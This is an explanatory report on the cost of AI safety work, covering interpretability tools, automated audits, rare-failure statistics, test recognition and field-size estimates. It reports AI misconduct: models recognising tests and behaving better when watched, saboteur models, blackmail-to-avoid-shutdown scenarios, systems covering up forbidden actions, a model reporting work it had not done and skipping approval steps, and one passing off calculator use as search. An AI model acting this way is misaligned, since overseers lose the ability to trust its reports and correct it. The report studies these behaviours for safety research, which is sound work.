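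Anthropic's filters were among the best available in the summer, and its Fable 5 was one of the two models that withstood FAR.AI's test in July. Yet those filters were no longer good enough for the models that came next. If a new model could do ten times as much damage each time someone misused it, its filters would have to let through a tenth as many attempts to keep the expected harm the same. This rising standard could force a pause even if each improvement to the filters cost no more than the last.

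## The record on explaining how models work

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model, whereas the filters that attackers try to get past check what it reads and writes. As a language model processes each piece of text, every layer of its network produces a list of thousands of numbers, called an activation. Individual units called neurons help compute these numbers. Researchers can inspect all of the numbers but still have to work out what they represent.

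Researchers have changed their unit of work several times in a few years, from single neurons to whole passages of machine-written explanation. Some of that work now takes far less labor, but they are still far from the original goal of explaining a whole model.

### From neurons to features

At first, researchers studied neurons one at a time, mostly in InceptionV1, an image classifier. They collected the inputs that made a neuron most active, guessed what it detected, and traced how it worked with others in a circuit, a group of neurons that together do a recognisable job. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, recalls that he and his colleagues found almost no interpretable neurons in InceptionV1's last layer, and that the most famous puzzling neuron responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Neurons in language models looked even harder to interpret. In 2023, Anthropic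 researchers scored the neurons of a small one-layer model for interpretability on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons packs several unrelated concepts into each neuron. If so, researchers have to separate the concepts before they can interpret them. They did this by training a second network, a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a long learned list. Ideally each feature has one meaning. Most of the work shifted from reading neurons to training this extra network, and people still had to work out what its features meant.

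Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says he learned little in the first half of that year, when the team was trying to improve a score for how well the autoencoders' features reconstructed a model's activations. The team learned more once it tried the tool on practical tasks. Sparse autoencoders were good at suggesting explanations that nobody had thought of. But when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect, much simpler methods did better, such as linear probes, which are basic classifiers trained on activations.

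### Labels written by AI

A large model has far too many neurons or features for people to label by hand. If a researcher who earns $150 an hour needs ten minutes for each neuron, labelling a million neurons would cost $25 million. An AI agent that costs $4 an hour would do it for about $670,000 at the same speed, and in practice it would probably be faster.

In 2023 Cammarata started a project at OpenAI that used one language model to explain the neurons of another. About 1.7 per cent of the neurons were interpretable by the project's most generous measure. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write descriptions of neurons and then tested the descriptions, for instance by using them to predict when a neuron would be active. Cammarata, who now works with them at the startup Goodfire, estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model,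 roughly 90 per cent of neuron poles (the positive or negative sign of a neuron's activation) have one main job and another 7 per cent have two related jobs. He doesn't yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent.

The figures of 1.7 and 90 per cent are not directly comparable, because they come from different models and different tools. Cammarata also warns that his own figure depends on the threshold for weak activity and on what counts as one job.

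A plausible label can also be worthless. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people, and the standard analysis identified parts of its brain as responding to human emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes similar failures in AI, where sparse autoencoders and several other methods have produced plausible explanations of networks with random settings, which had learned nothing. Labels that are cheap to produce therefore need controls, which add to the cost.

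### Translating activity into text

The newest tools skip the list of features and describe an activation in ordinary sentences. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about activations, and these did at least as well as the best earlier methods on tests of finding hidden behaviour. Someone still has to know what to ask. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed that requirement by using two copies of the model under study. One copy receives an activation and writes a short description of it. The other reads only the description and tries to rebuild the original activation. Training rewards descriptions that make the rebuilt version accurate, as measured by the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

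FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activation) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

A fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0 is no better than guessing the average activation every time, and 1 is perfect. The tools that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested reached 0.6 to 0.8 on models as large as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

They also published the computing time they used, which is rare in this field. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model, the main stage of training took 1.5 days on 16 high-end graphics processors and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. That is 576 processor-hours, or about $1,700 at an assumed $3 an hour. The FVE grows roughly as the logarithm of the number of training steps, so training one of these tools for longer clearly brings diminishing returns.

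The translations helped researchers explain why an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to messages written in English. The translations showed that the model was representing the user as a Russian speaker long before it replied, which led researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in its original language. The translations also revealed signs that the model recognised when it was being tested. These signs appeared in more than 5 per cent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested in its written output.

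Descriptions also contain a substantial number of false claims about the text the model was reading, and more training didn't reduce them. People can check these claims against the text, but they can't directly check claims about what the model was representing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur across many tokens and confirm important findings with other methods, which may take more effort. As in other AI-assisted research, the effort needed to generate hypotheses has fallen faster than the effort needed to check them.

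Running the tool also takes a lot of compute. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript means generating 5 million tokens. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced this by averaging activations over a stretch of text and describing the average. With 64-token stretches, the same transcript needs only about 80,000 tokens of description. Averaging made it easier to catch a model inventing facts over a whole passage, but harder to recover a secret word that showed up mainly in one place.

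Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether longer training makes the tool more useful, using the small open model Qwen3-8B. All their test scores rose sharply in the first 100 rounds of training. Over the next 400, some kept rising, but others stalled or fell, even as the reconstructions improved. One likely reason is that a description can help to rebuild an activation by quoting the text, which is of little use to someone looking for hidden reasoning. Feeding in activations from many layers and, near the end of training, rewarding true claims worked better than training for longer, and improved most of the scores.

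Some of these tests will soon need replacing. One checks whether the tool can bring out facts that Qwen3-8B encodes from a text but can't report, such as the writer's native language. Claude Opus 4.8 can report many of these facts from the text alone, so to test the tool on a model like that, researchers have to find other facts that the model encodes but can't report.

| Unit of work | Scale reached | Main cost | Evidence of quality |
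|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons and circuits, read by people | InceptionV1, an image classifier | Researchers' time | Almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer |
| Sparse autoencoders | Language models in commercial use | Training an extra network | Good for new hypotheses; simpler tools detect known concepts better |
| Labels written by AI | Models with up to trillions of parameters | AI agents' time | 1.7% of neurons interpretable in 2023; about 90% of poles with one main job in 2026 |
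| Translation into text | Claude Opus 4.6 | 576 processor-hours to train for Gemma-3-27B, then about 500 tokens per description | FVE of 0.6 to 0.8, with many false details |

It may be possible to translate activations into words with less computation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the J++ lens, which reads concepts out of an activation with a single mathematical step at each layer instead of a second language model. It outputs only a handful of words, so it loses much of the detail that makes the longer descriptions useful.

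### Why Anthropic's team changed its aim

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand neural networks fully by splitting them into components and describing how they interact. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced on 3 December that the team now prioritizes work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Most of Lindsey's reasons are about urgency. Companies watch for misbehaviour largely by reading what a model writes, including its reasoning, but newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover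 up forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out why.

The team had also found it difficult to give a complete account of a model's mechanisms, while translation into text was proving tractable. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools on its working systems. Lindsey cautions that the tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, so for now their cost is added to that of other safeguards.

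DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier and described it in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Nanda's favourite example is a safety test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared perfectly behaved because it could tell it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers took the difference between the model's activations on prompts describing a test and on prompts describing a real user, then subtracted that difference while the model ran. This made the model act less as though it were in a test. The method is among the simplest in interpretability, and Nanda notes that such work became possible only once models were capable enough to show the behaviour.

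Neither team's decision is strong evidence that fully explaining a model has become more expensive. If a hazard is a year away and a project would take ten, it makes sense to work on something else even if the project's cost hasn't changed.

### The case for full explanation

Cammarata thinks the field gave up on neurons because of a mistake. The neuron that seemed to mix cats and cars was responding to a V shape common to both, he argues, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. He blames the confusing last layer of InceptionV1 on flaws in the network's design and on weak tools. When he trained a version with ordinary design improvements, on the same data and at the same size, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly readable. If he is right, researchers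 spent years paying for extra networks to separate concepts that the neurons had not mixed, and AI agents could now study the original neurons directly and on a large scale.

Work from Anthropic's fellowship programme supports part of this. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it active. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent of sampled cases or fewer. Part 2 used neurons to detect harmful text without extra training. This method generally worked better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

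*Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the best models' inner workings. That figure can be compatible with Cammarata's 90 per cent, because labelling every neuron doesn't explain how the neurons together produce an answer.

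Explaining how a model's neurons interact gets harder as the model grows. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep active on each token for their predictions to stay almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Labelling twenty times as many neurons is affordable if agents do it, but those neurons can form about 400 times as many pairs, and a full explanation has to account for how they interact.

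In a model with a million neurons, and so two million poles, the unexplained 2 to 4 per cent is 40,000 to 80,000 poles. A developer who wants to improve a chatbot can ignore them, but someone who wants to rule out a hidden aim can't, because the aim might depend on them.

### Lower prices or a different goal?

One way to read this history is that labelling and translation came to need fewer resources, like other tasks where the answer already lies in the data, while complete explanation came to need more. The first half is true of human labour, since a person can read each description in seconds once someone has trained a translation tool. But the computing required went up, because a translation tool has to run a whole language model, whereas a linear probe needs only a little arithmetic for each activation. Most descriptions, like most of AlphaFold's predictions, are also routine output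 rather than major findings.

The second half of the claim, that larger models cost more to explain, has much less support. Larger models contain more to explain, which is a good reason to expect rising costs, but nobody has compared the cost of fully explaining one language model with the cost of fully explaining the next.

The leading teams changed their aim, so costs can't be compared across most of the record. A score for readable neurons, a score for rebuilt activations and a hidden flaw traced to its source have no common unit. Comparisons are still possible within a single kind of work. For example, returns to training a translation tool are logarithmic at best. Anyone could also test how far labelling has improved by running today's agents on the model that OpenAI studied in 2023 and scoring them by the 2023 rules.

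No one has yet fully explained a language model, so there is no initial cost to compare with the cost of later explanations. Cammarata says his improved InceptionV1 is the first non-trivial network he feels he mostly understands, and it only classifies images. A first cost estimate would require someone to understand a language model that well and others to be able to check the claim.

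## What it costs to show that a model is safe

Nobody can yet explain how a whole language model works internally, so developers judge its safety mainly by testing its behavior. Each test is now cheap to run, but supporting a claim such as "this model deceives users less than once in a million conversations" can still be very expensive because it takes millions of tests.

### Automated audits

Researchers used to test by hand whether a model would blackmail someone to avoid shutdown. They invented a company, wrote its emails, made software tools for the model to use, ran the model, read the transcripts and added up the results. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, which uses AI models to do most of this work and reduces the hands-on effort to minutes. Anthropic later used Petri to score some of the repairs made by its automated researchers.

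To test a model with Petri, a researcher writes a short description of a situation, called a seed instruction. An auditor model invents the people, documents and tools, then talks to the target model for up to 30 turns, going back to try another approach if the target resists. A judge model scores the transcript for sycophancy, deception and other traits. *Inspect Petri*, the guide from Meridian Labs, the nonprofit that now maintains the tool, lists more than 170 seeds and 38 traits, and estimates that a full run takes a few hours.

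According to Meridian Labs' *Running Audits*, the auditor usually accounts for most of the computing because it processes the whole conversation at every turn. If each turn adds the same amount of text, doubling the length of an audit roughly quadruples the text the auditor processes, unless the software compresses the history.

People still have to read some of the transcripts. In an Anthropic experiment with three saboteur models and some harmless ones, the automated auditor exposed only one of the saboteurs. A human auditor caught the other two by reading a selection of transcripts. *Petri 2.0* produces 362 transcripts for each model, so reading all of them at ten minutes each would take about 60 hours and cost about $9,000 at $150 an hour.

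### Short questions and long tasks

Some safety claims concern what a model can do, such as whether it could help someone carry out dangerous laboratory work. The cheapest way to test this is with short questions, which experts write once and a program can then use to mark any number of models' answers. *Long-Form Tasks*, by Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink, explains why the UK AI Security Institute wanted more than this. Short questions test knowledge, but a person attempting an experiment needs help with planning and with choices that depend on one another. The best test is to give one group of people an AI model and another only the internet, then compare their results, but such a study is slow and expensive.

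As a compromise, the institute asked the model for a complete plan. In one task, the model has to explain how to make a petunia resistant to a pesticide without letting the new gene spread to other plants. A good answer is more than 3,000 tokens long, about ten times the length of an answer to a short question, and would take an expert several hours to write. Another language model marks each plan ten times against an expert's scoring guide, and the median mark is used as the score.

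Such a task takes little work to run but a lot to build. Experts have to list every approach that could work, because the marking model gives a low score to a valid method missing from the marking guide. Pencharz and colleagues needed several rounds of revision, and little of that work carried over to the next task. When experts checked a sample of petunia plans that the marking model had passed, they lowered the marks of more than 70 per cent, often because a plan didn't name the exact piece of DNA that would carry the gene. These results date from before February 2025, and newer models may mark better, but someone still has to decide what a good plan must contain.

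### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose a model fails at random in one conversation out of n. The chance that N independent conversations all go well is (1 − 1/n)^N. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below 1 in n, testers need enough failure-free conversations to bring that chance down to 5 per cent:

(1 − 1/n)^N = 0.05, so N ≈ 3n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded from 2.996. If one failure occurs during the test, the requirement rises to about 4.7n.

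The table shows the cost of a failure-free test at two prices, an assumed 1 cent per chat reply and $96 per 24-hour task. The second price is based on the $4 an hour that Anthropic's automated researchers cost in model usage.

| Claim: fewer than one failure in | Failure-free trials needed | Cost with chat replies | Cost with day-long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 300 | $3 | $28,800 |
| 10,000 | 30,000 | $300 | $2.9 million |
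| 1 million | 3 million | $30,000 | $288 million |
| 100 million | 300 million | $3 million | $29 billion |

Showing that a model meets a safety claim ten times as strong costs ten times as much. If each tenfold increase in strength counts as one finding, this is Rescher's logarithmic law in base 10. Here the law follows from probability theory rather than from a disputed historical record.

By the same rule, perfect behaviour in all 362 of a model's Petri conversations would rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 120. That rate would apply only to the situations in the seeds, which researchers choose because they might provoke misbehaviour. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) therefore treats the scores as useful mainly for comparing models.

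A heavily used model has to be shown to fail very rarely. At a million queries a day, a failure rate of one in a million produces an average of one failure a day. To show that a model will average less than one failure over a year of use, testers would need three years' worth of queries without a failure. The rule also can't be used to estimate how often deliberate attacks will succeed, because attackers don't choose their requests at random.

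Mistakes by the judge increase the number of trials and the time spent checking results. If the judge misses half of all failures, the test needs twice as many trials. If it wrongly flags one in every 1,000 good conversations, a test of 3 million conversations produces 3,000 false alarms, which would take a person 500 hours to check at ten minutes each.

### Sampling from an unsafe copy

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to measure rare failures with fewer samples. They began with 313 undisguised harmful requests. Two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, each answered 1.6 per cent of the requests harmfully when they gave only their most likely answer. Over 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of the requests and Qwen to 64 per cent.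 A test with one answer per request would have missed most of these failures.

Their method, importance sampling, starts by making an unsafe version of the model. They shift its activations towards harmful answers while it runs, much as Anthropic shifted Sonnet 4.5's to make it act less as though it were in a test. The unsafe version fails often, so a few hundred answers include plenty of failures. Each harmful answer then counts only in proportion to how likely the original model was to give it:

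estimated risk = average of h × (probability under the original ÷ probability under the unsafe version)

Here h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other. Suppose 50 of 500 answers are harmful, and the original model was a thousand times less likely to give each of them. Each harmful answer then counts as 0.001 of a failure, and all 50 count as 0.05, so the estimated risk is 0.05 ÷ 500, or 1 in 10,000.

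These estimates agreed with ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. With that saving, the same number of samples can support a claim that failures are about ten times rarer. The advantage was larger for rarer failures, which suggests that the number of samples needed could also grow more slowly as failures become rarer. In principle, that number depends on how closely the unsafe version imitates the original's failures, and needn't grow tenfold each time those failures become ten times rarer. If this held for very rare failures, this kind of estimate would no longer get more expensive as the failures became rarer. So far, Angell and colleagues have checked the method against only 10,000 ordinary samples per request. One of their estimates is 5 in a trillion, which is too low to confirm by ordinary sampling.

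The method also needs a reliable judge and access to the model's weights, which outside testers usually lack. Angell and colleagues tried it only on single exchanges with models that don't reason before answering. Most importantly, the unsafe version has to fail in the same ways as the original. If the unsafe version mostly produces insults while the original occasionally leaks private data, the estimate will probably be too low, and testers may see no sign of the mistake in the sample.

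Each estimate also applies to one exact wording. Phi-4, another open model, had about a one-in-a-million chance of answering a request for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. A harmless-looking rewording raised this to 19 per cent. Angell and colleagues used the estimates for 30 per cent of their reworded requests to predict the worst risks among the rest, and the predictions were good. But both groups contained rewordings of the same 309 requests, so this was easier than predicting the risks from new users' requests.

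### When a test becomes too easy

A benchmark of 1,000 requests records about 100 failures by a model that fails 10 per cent of the time, but only about one by a model that fails 0.1 per cent of the time. With so few failures, luck largely determines which of two good models looks safer. Claude Opus 4.5 responded properly to 99.78 per cent of the plainly harmful requests in one of Anthropic's standard tests. Measuring a tenfold lower failure rate with the same relative precision takes ten times as many requests, so this part of benchmark saturation follows from the same arithmetic as the 3n rule. A benchmark of harder requests needs fewer of them to produce the same number of failures, but its score doesn't measure the same thing as the old one.

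Tests of dangerous abilities have a different problem when models saturate them. A low score is evidence that a model can't do something, but a perfect score gives no evidence of a limit. Claude Opus 4.6 solved nearly all the hacking exercises in Cybench when it had 30 attempts at each. Developers then need harder tasks, which take experts longer to write and mark. AI systems could reduce this work if they learn to write good tests, as Petri's auditor already does for some kinds of behaviour.

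### When a model recognises the test

A perfect record on safety tests is weaker evidence that a model is safe if the model knew it was being tested. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, showed models a transcript of a Petri audit beside one of real use and asked which was more realistic. If models couldn't tell the two apart, they would choose the audit about half the time. In one set of runs, the audit was chosen 66 per cent of the time with Claude Haiku 4.5, 12 per cent with the stronger Sonnet 4.6 and 3 per cent with the still stronger Opus 4.7. Three models from one company are a small sample, but the result suggests that more capable models will need more realistic tests.

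To make audits more realistic, Ahlqvist and colleagues propose having the auditor draft several versions of each message and a copy of the target model criticise them and pick the most realistic. This raised the audit's win rate from 10 to 26 per cent on Sonnet 4.6, but only from 2 to 7 per cent on Opus 4.8. With similar computing, testers could instead have run audits with about eight times as many turns, which uncovered more misbehaviour. Win rates rose roughly linearly as computing grew exponentially, so each further gain in realism took more computing than the last.

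Making a test more realistic can also weaken it. When Anthropic made Petri's scenarios more natural, signs of test recognition in Claude models fell by a median of 47 per cent. But some models then overlooked the opportunity to misbehave, because it came later and among more ordinary material. Anthropic also reports that Claude Mythos 5, like Opus 4.6, sometimes recognises a test without mentioning it, so a model that doesn't mention being tested wasn't necessarily fooled.

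Models are much less likely to recognise a test when it replays a real conversation. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes taking recent ChatGPT conversations, removing the old model's last reply and having the new model write its own. GPT-5.2 classed 5.1 per cent of these replays as tests, compared with 5.4 per cent of real conversations and almost 100 per cent of traditional tests. For ordinary chat, this method has therefore removed most of the problem. Once the system is running, testing more situations takes computing power rather than people's time.

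OpenAI doesn't expect replay to measure failures rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At a billion messages a day, a failure just below that rate would still happen about 5,000 times daily. Replay's forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, but the worst miss for GPT-5.4 was much larger. It involved "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. They attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated and real systems, which better engineering could reduce.

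Old conversations also contain only situations that users have already created, so they can't show what a model would do the first time someone gives it a new kind of power.

### Failures that take days to appear

In Ahlqvist and colleagues' more realistic audits, Opus 4.8 sometimes reported work it hadn't done and skipped steps that required approval. These failures appeared in long workflows. The standard audits were shorter and gave the model fewer opportunities to fail in these ways.

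Some failures depend on unfinished work that builds up over time, or on a mistake made the day before. They won't appear in the first hour of a task, however often testers repeat it. Testers therefore can't replace one 24-hour trial with 24 one-hour trials, as they could if failures were equally likely in every hour, and have to pay for the whole task each time. Running thousands of copies at once saves calendar time, but a test of week-long work still takes at least a week.

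Better simulations could make long trials cheaper and safer. OpenAI used 120,000 records of its employees' work with coding agents to simulate how a new model would behave, with a second language model imitating the files and software. When the second model had access to the original code and records of earlier tool use, a classifier could hardly distinguish the simulations from real work. Simulation removes the risk of running an untested agent on live systems, but the agent still has to carry out every step of the task.

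### Failures without a benchmark

*How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170, or 81 per cent, tested only known risks. Another 33 searched for new examples of risks that researchers already expected. Five covered problems that are well documented elsewhere in machine learning but that safety tests tend to neglect, such as poor performance on unfamiliar data. Only two could reveal failures that nobody had foreseen.

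The imbalance arises partly because a benchmark's designers have to decide what to measure before they can score it. Audits and replays can search more widely. In a retrospective test, OpenAI's automated audit of replayed conversations would have found calculator hacking before the affected model's release, even though this behaviour wasn't on the original list of failures. But running more trials helps only if the judge recognises a new behaviour as a failure.

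Even for known risks, many benchmarks support only weak claims. Of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 68 per cent tested single exchanges and 79 per cent relied mainly on pass or fail rates. Only 36 distinguished between more and less serious harms, and 14 of those justified their scale. A model that is rude once in 1,000 answers can therefore score worse than one that explains how to make a weapon once in 10,000. The review gives every benchmark equal weight, whether or not developers rely on it, so it describes the available tests better than the quality of any company's safety assessment. Correcting these faults would take work, but it is possible in principle.

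### Replacing trials with knowledge

The 3n rule applies when testers know nothing about a model except its test results. Better tools can make each trial cheaper, more realistic and easier to judge, but they can't reduce the number of trials needed unless testers also know something about where or how the model fails.

Yu and colleagues recommend combining a benchmark's failure rate with data on how often people make the kind of request it tests. Suppose 1 in 10,000 messages asks for something harmful, and a model passes 300 tests drawn at random from those messages. The tests show that the model fails on fewer than 1 in 100 harmful requests, so these requests cause fewer than one failure per million messages overall. Reaching the same bound by testing randomly chosen messages of all kinds would take 3 million tests. However, the bound from the 300 tests doesn't cover failures on ordinary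 requests, and it no longer holds if people making harmful requests change how they ask.

Ordinary use eventually supplies the missing trials. A model that handles a billion messages a day produces enough in three days to support a claim of fewer than one failure per billion messages, if every message goes well and a reliable judge checks them all. This evidence comes too late for a failure that must never happen. It also applies only to that model, so developers have to collect new evidence for the next one.

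## The size of the field and expert estimates of the work left

The records of separate safety problems have no common unit, so nobody can add them up to get a cost for the whole field. One problem is measured in hours of expert attack, another in the accuracy of reconstructed activations, and another in consecutive trials without a failure. The alternative is to count the people and money going into the field and ask experienced researchers how much work is left. The counts are rough but usable. The estimates of remaining work are much weaker, and the most detailed one relies heavily on figures that chatbots supplied.

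### People and money

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) gives the fullest count of the field. McAleese searched for AI safety organisations, visited their websites and estimated each one's full-time-equivalent staff. The technical side grew from about 300 people in 2022 to 600 in 2025, and the non-technical side, which covers policy, governance and advocacy, grew from about 100 to 500. An exponential curve fitted to the technical data since 2010 rises by 21 per cent a year, doubling roughly every three and a half years. McAleese's 2022 model had predicted 484 technical staff for 2025, fewer than the 604 he counted.

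Readers who work in the field found both undercounts and overcounts in McAleese's figures. One, from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, put its technical staff at 18 rather than McAleese's 10, and said many Chinese groups were missing. Another, from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, thought perhaps a quarter of its 25 listed staff did relevant work. Such errors affect the growth rate less than the total, as long as they stay the same from year to year. But they may change, because a field that becomes popular also attracts people who relabel their existing work.

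The funding data are worse. *Field Building Analysis*, a wiki page, gives a second-hand estimate of $110–130 million in philanthropic funding for 2024. An estimate for one year can't show a trend, and this one excludes spending by AI companies and governments, even though they employ several of the largest teams on McAleese's list.

Headcounts are also becoming a poorer measure of effort, because AI agents now do some of the work and are not counted as staff. The nine agents in Anthropic's April experiment worked a total of 800 hours in five days, about what one full-time researcher works in five months.

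Growth of 21 per cent a year could mean quick or very slow progress, depending on how much more effort each new finding takes. When a workforce grows at a constant rate, its total effort to date eventually grows at the same rate, and at 21 per cent a year that total takes 12 years to grow tenfold. The field would therefore make one more major finding every 12 years under Rescher's base-10 law, while its stock of findings would grow by 10 per cent a year under a square-root law. Data on the field's output could show which law fits better, but there is no agreed way to measure that output.

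### No agreed measure of output

Economists who found declining research productivity in other fields could divide an output, such as chip density or crop yield, by research effort. Safety researchers have only partial substitutes for such an output. The number of papers tends to rise with the number of people writing them. A benchmark score covers one kind of failure and stops being informative once most models do well. The number of real incidents seems more direct, but it depends on how many people use AI and what they let it do, so it could rise while each model became safer.

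Capabilities researchers can combine many tests into one number, as the Epoch Capabilities Index does. A safety equivalent would need an agreed list of failures and a weight for each. A list drawn up a few years ago might not have included models recognising when they are being tested. Averaging would also be harder, because a model that does better on nine kinds of failure and much worse on the tenth may be more dangerous overall. Anthropic calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging", even though it has published some of the best measurements available.

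The ideal measure of safety research would be how much it reduces the chance of a catastrophe. At present, estimates of that reduction can only come from expert opinion, and they can change for reasons unrelated to the research.

### Olah's scale

Chris Olah of Anthropic posted a diagram that compares how hard alignment might be with other problems, using the labels trivial, steam engine, Apollo, P versus NP, and impossible. P versus NP is the question of whether computers could quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, puts numbers on these labels by estimating how many person-years each effort took.

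| Effort | Person-years | Period | Work counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam-engine safety | 15,000–30,000 | About 200 years | Safety work only, including boiler inspection |
| Rocketry up to the end of Apollo | 3.3–3.7 million | 69 years | All the engineering |
| P versus NP | 3,000–6,000 so far | 55 years | Mathematics, including some related work |
| AI safety | 3,600–27,000 so far | 25 years | Safety and alignment research, with some theory of how models learn |

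Most of these figures are rough estimates that the essayist asked chatbots to make, mainly Anthropic's Claude Opus and OpenAI's ChatGPT. For AI safety, the chatbots started from McAleese's data and adjusted it for people he had missed. ChatGPT estimated 3,500 to 7,900 person-years in one answer and 12,000 to 26,000 in another. The essayist found no clear reason for the differences and combined the lowest and highest figures to get a middle value of about 10,000.

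If the technical workforce grew by 21 per cent a year until it reached 604, as on McAleese's curve, it would have done about 3,500 person-years of work. The bottom of the essay's range is therefore close to what a strict headcount gives, and the top is nearly eight times as high.

The essayist then compares AI safety with the older efforts after a similar amount of work. By about 1870, after 3,600 person-years, steam engineers had the safety valve and the first two laws of thermodynamics, with 75 to 88 per cent of the work still to do. By the 1880s, after 10,000 person-years, they were close to finished. Rocket engineers had put in 10,000 person-years by about 1950, when they were test-firing captured German V-2s. The essayist thinks AI safety is less advanced than steam safety was at that stage but more advanced than rocketry was, and so places its difficulty between the two.

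The comparison with steam is stronger than it looks. Boiler inspectors account for 10,000 to 20,000 of the person-years, and inspection is necessary but rarely discovers anything new. Excluding inspection, steam safety took roughly 2,600 to 9,500 person-years. AI safety has probably used about as much already, and nobody thinks it is finished. The comparison with Apollo is weaker because the Apollo total includes all the engineering, which overstates what safety alone required. The essayist also argues partly from the fact that investors are betting heavily on human-level AI, whereas few people in 1954 expected a Moon landing soon. That is evidence about how soon powerful AI might arrive, not how much safety work remains.

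### What "10 to 20 per cent done" would mean

The essayist guesses that the field is 10 to 20 per cent done. If this is a share of the total effort, and the field has used 10,000 person-years, the whole job takes 50,000 to 100,000 person-years. If it is a share of the findings needed, the total depends on how quickly the effort per finding rises. The table shows the results for each law if total effort keeps growing by 21 per cent a year. The calculation for the logarithmic law uses one major finding so far and a total of either five or ten needed.

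| How costs rise | Total effort if 20% done | Years from now | Total effort if 10% done | Years from now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every finding costs the same | 50,000 person-years | 8 | 100,000 person-years | 12 |
| Square-root law | 250,000 person-years | 17 | 1 million person-years | 24 |
| Logarithmic law, base 10 | 100 million person-years | 48 | 10 trillion person-years | 109 |

Depending on the cost law, the same guess about progress could mean that the field needs either eight years or over a century. The choice of law matters far more than the choice between 10 and 20 per cent, and no one has good evidence for one law over another across the whole field.

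The essayist assumes AI will become powerful enough to make the problem urgent in perhaps 5 to 20 years, concludes that the field probably won't finish in time, and wants to more than double its growth rate. If every finding takes the same effort, doubling the growth rate to 42 per cent would cut the 8 to 12 years in the table to about 6 to 8. Under the logarithmic law, decades of work would remain even with that growth.

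The essayist also expects the remaining work in AI safety to resemble aviation or nuclear safety, where engineers add layers of precautions and patch one weakness after another until the system is safe enough. Even if that sounds manageable, it involves many dissimilar problems of widely varying difficulty, which is the condition for logarithmic returns in Cotton-Barratt's model.

P versus NP has taken a few thousand person-years of work, far less than Apollo, but it ranks higher on the scale because few people can contribute and extra money helps little. The essayist argues that placing alignment there requires believing that most current work won't apply to AI systems much smarter than people, and that success depends on an abstract advance that hardly anyone is working on. The essayist doubts this but can't rule it out. AI has recently proved famous conjectures, which suggests that the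 scarcity of mathematical talent is less of an obstacle than it was, at least for problems already stated precisely.

### Why some researchers became more hopeful

Some researchers think most of the work is already done. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who had worked at the safety organisations FAR.AI and Redwood Research, left his job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction, even if alignment research makes no further progress, from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent.

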